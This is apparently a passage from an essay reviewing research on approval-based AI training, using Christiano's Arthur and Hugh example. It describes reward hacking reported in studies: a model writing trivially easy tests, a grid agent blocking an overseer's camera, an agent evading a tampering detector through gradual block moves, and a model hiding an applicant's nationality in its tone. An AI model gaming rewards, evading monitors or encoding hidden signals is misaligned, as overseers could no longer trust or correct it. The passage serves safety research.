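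Across four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This shows that a method can score high accuracy without knowing anything about the person. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the model never saw.

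Random variation explains only part of what the models missed. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

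Other prompts and models also failed to recover most of it. In both cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on human answers, the fine-tuned version recovered less, even though its answers in one case had become almost as varied as people's. Similarly, in the economic games that Park and colleagues used, models fine-tuned on participants' responses had the lowest errors, 0.24 and 0.25, but gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

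This matters because Christiano's arguments depend on Hugh being unusually careful. A predictor that falls back on the average answer would replace Hugh's judgement with an ordinary person's, especially on questions where his differs. Arthur could still do well on plans that almost everyone rates alike. The models also did better on some subjects than others. The model recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific differences on ten questions about people's support for policies, but less than a hundredth on 29 other questions.

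### Predicting what a person will reward

Arthur would have an advantage over these simulations, because it could learn from Hugh's own ratings of similar actions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data closer to this situation. In the dataset, 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety. They then rated 29,347 responses from AI models, usually comparing several responses to the same message.

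Adding information about the individual improved predictions of which response people would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everybody's preferences. People differed in stable ways, particularly in how much they liked long answers, but the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure these differences well. Hugh could supply far more ratings, although it is unclear how much they would help. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that invited 530 of the participants back two years later and found that training on an individual's preferences brought only marginal gains.

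Their other findings raise the question of whether the model should predict Hugh's quick ratings or his reflective approval. Features the survey didn't cover, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as closely related to people's ratings as text-based measures of the qualities they had said they cared about. Participants who prioritised a quality did, however, favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. If Hugh says he values accuracy but also rewards length, a predictor trained on his ratings will learn to predict higher ratings for longer answers, and a search for high ratings will produce long answers. Predicting his reflective approval might correct for this, but the training data contain his quick ratings.

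Asking people for their criteria can still help. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models given no information about a user chose the response that suited that user 70% to 75% of the time, while a judge given the user's actual criteria did so 98% to 99% of the time. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what the user wanted. But the criteria came from what users said they needed, which may not be what they would reward.

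Models that predict ratings directly are not yet very accurate. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained on human ratings of personalised responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Leading language models did about as well as judges. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any single judge could do.

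### Optimising a learned rating

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system searches for answers that a learned rating overrates. Collecting human ratings for every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true ratings. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, either by picking the best-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning.

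The imitators' scores kept rising. The true score rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell. Gao and his co-authors found that simple formulas fit these curves. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's. The gain in the true score is roughly

*d*(α − β*d*) when picking the best of *n* answers, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

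Here α is how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and β is how quickly the imitator's errors undo the benefit. Their values differ between the two methods and between reward models. Larger imitators and more training data delayed the decline.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented figures) when picking the best of *n*, the true score peaks when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. If the formula still held beyond that point, the whole gain would disappear at about 200 billion answers. The earlier calculation of how many candidates Arthur can safely consider assumed a few disastrous exploits, but these curves show that a learned rating can also become misleading gradually as the number of candidates grows.

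An important limit of the experiment is that it measured only learned vulnerabilities, not inherited ones. The large reward model's scores counted as true by definition, so an answer that fooled that model would have counted as good.

Developers still mostly contain this problem instead of removing its cause. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report in *MONA* that developers usually respond to bad behaviour by changing the reward once they notice it. This works only if somebody notices what went wrong. Developers also stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, a penalty that the silent teacher satisfied. Quantilizers would limit the search itself, but would reduce performance.

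One of the paper's experiments shows the same pattern in a more realistic task. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A second language model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem, and the program earned its reward by passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

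None of these studies optimised strongly against a model of one particular person and then had that person judge the result. That experiment would test Arthur's design much more directly.

### Separating the rating from the action

Other researchers have tested approval itself. In the example from Christiano's essay, action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Arthur is not influenced by this because it compares X and Y under the same beliefs. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method.

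At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Suppose action X deserves a rating of 0.5 and action Y deserves 0.6, but carrying out X raises the next rating by 0.2. If the agent draws each action half the time, then whichever action it asks about, it will have carried out X in half of those cases. Both ratings therefore rise by 0.1 on average, and the agent learns that Y is better. If it always asked about the action it had just taken, X would be rated 0.7 and Y 0.6, so it would learn to prefer X.

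The researchers proved that the method removes the incentive to tamper if tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. They tested it in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Its feedback depends on the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
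| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% is mostly accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that learns from approval of its current action tampers when it comes across a block, but has no reason to create opportunities to tamper later. With another learning algorithm, separating the actions reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

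Uesato and colleagues also tried to train the agent not to tamper by penalising behaviour that a learned detector flagged. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results address the real Hugh more than the predicted one. The "human" approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so the experiment assumed a good source of approval and tested whether the agent would interfere with its delivery. The proof also excludes the harder case that Christiano's critic raised, in which an argument persuades Hugh.

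### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. This forecast must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can then learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can foresee. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim.

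In one test of MONA, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.01. The agent can get both boxes into the hole if it first pushes one in front of the camera to block its view. Ordinary training rewards this blocking move because it leads to an extra point later. Under MONA, the move loses 0.01 points and earns no approval from an overseer who sees no legitimate use for it.

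MONA prevented multi-step cheating in this test and in both of the paper's tests with language models, including the programming task. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step, for instance by making an action sound more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough to judge, which is similar to Christiano's advice to keep actions small. The drawback is that the agent won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand.

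Another test comes closer to steering a simulation. A language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary whether to grant the loan. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to encode the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

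The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the summary's approval. The hidden signals came back because they moved the frozen copy towards decisions that scored well. The agent had learned to influence a simulated decision-maker by choosing what that decision-maker read, with no human overseer involved.

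A more capable predictor could cause a related problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a summary will do. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. The forecast would predict the reward, not what the overseer would think of the method.

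### A learned overseer in place of a perfect one

In the grid test, the overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced these perfect forecasts with learned ones. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.

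| | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best calibrated learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original study. Only the last row comes from a new experiment, in which the agent never cheated but usually failed to do the task at all.

Heath attributes this to under-optimisation, or too little training. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes some skill, so an agent that fails at everything cannot cheat. With more training, it might have learned the task or learned to cheat. Alternatively, the classifiers may have been too noisy to teach either behaviour.

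The experiment was also very small, with one simple environment and only one run of most configurations. The overseer had learned from examples of cheating, which a real overseer may lack because people can't label a form of manipulation they haven't recognised. The result therefore provides almost no evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath notes, learned judges in general can fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and can be more or less confident than they should be.
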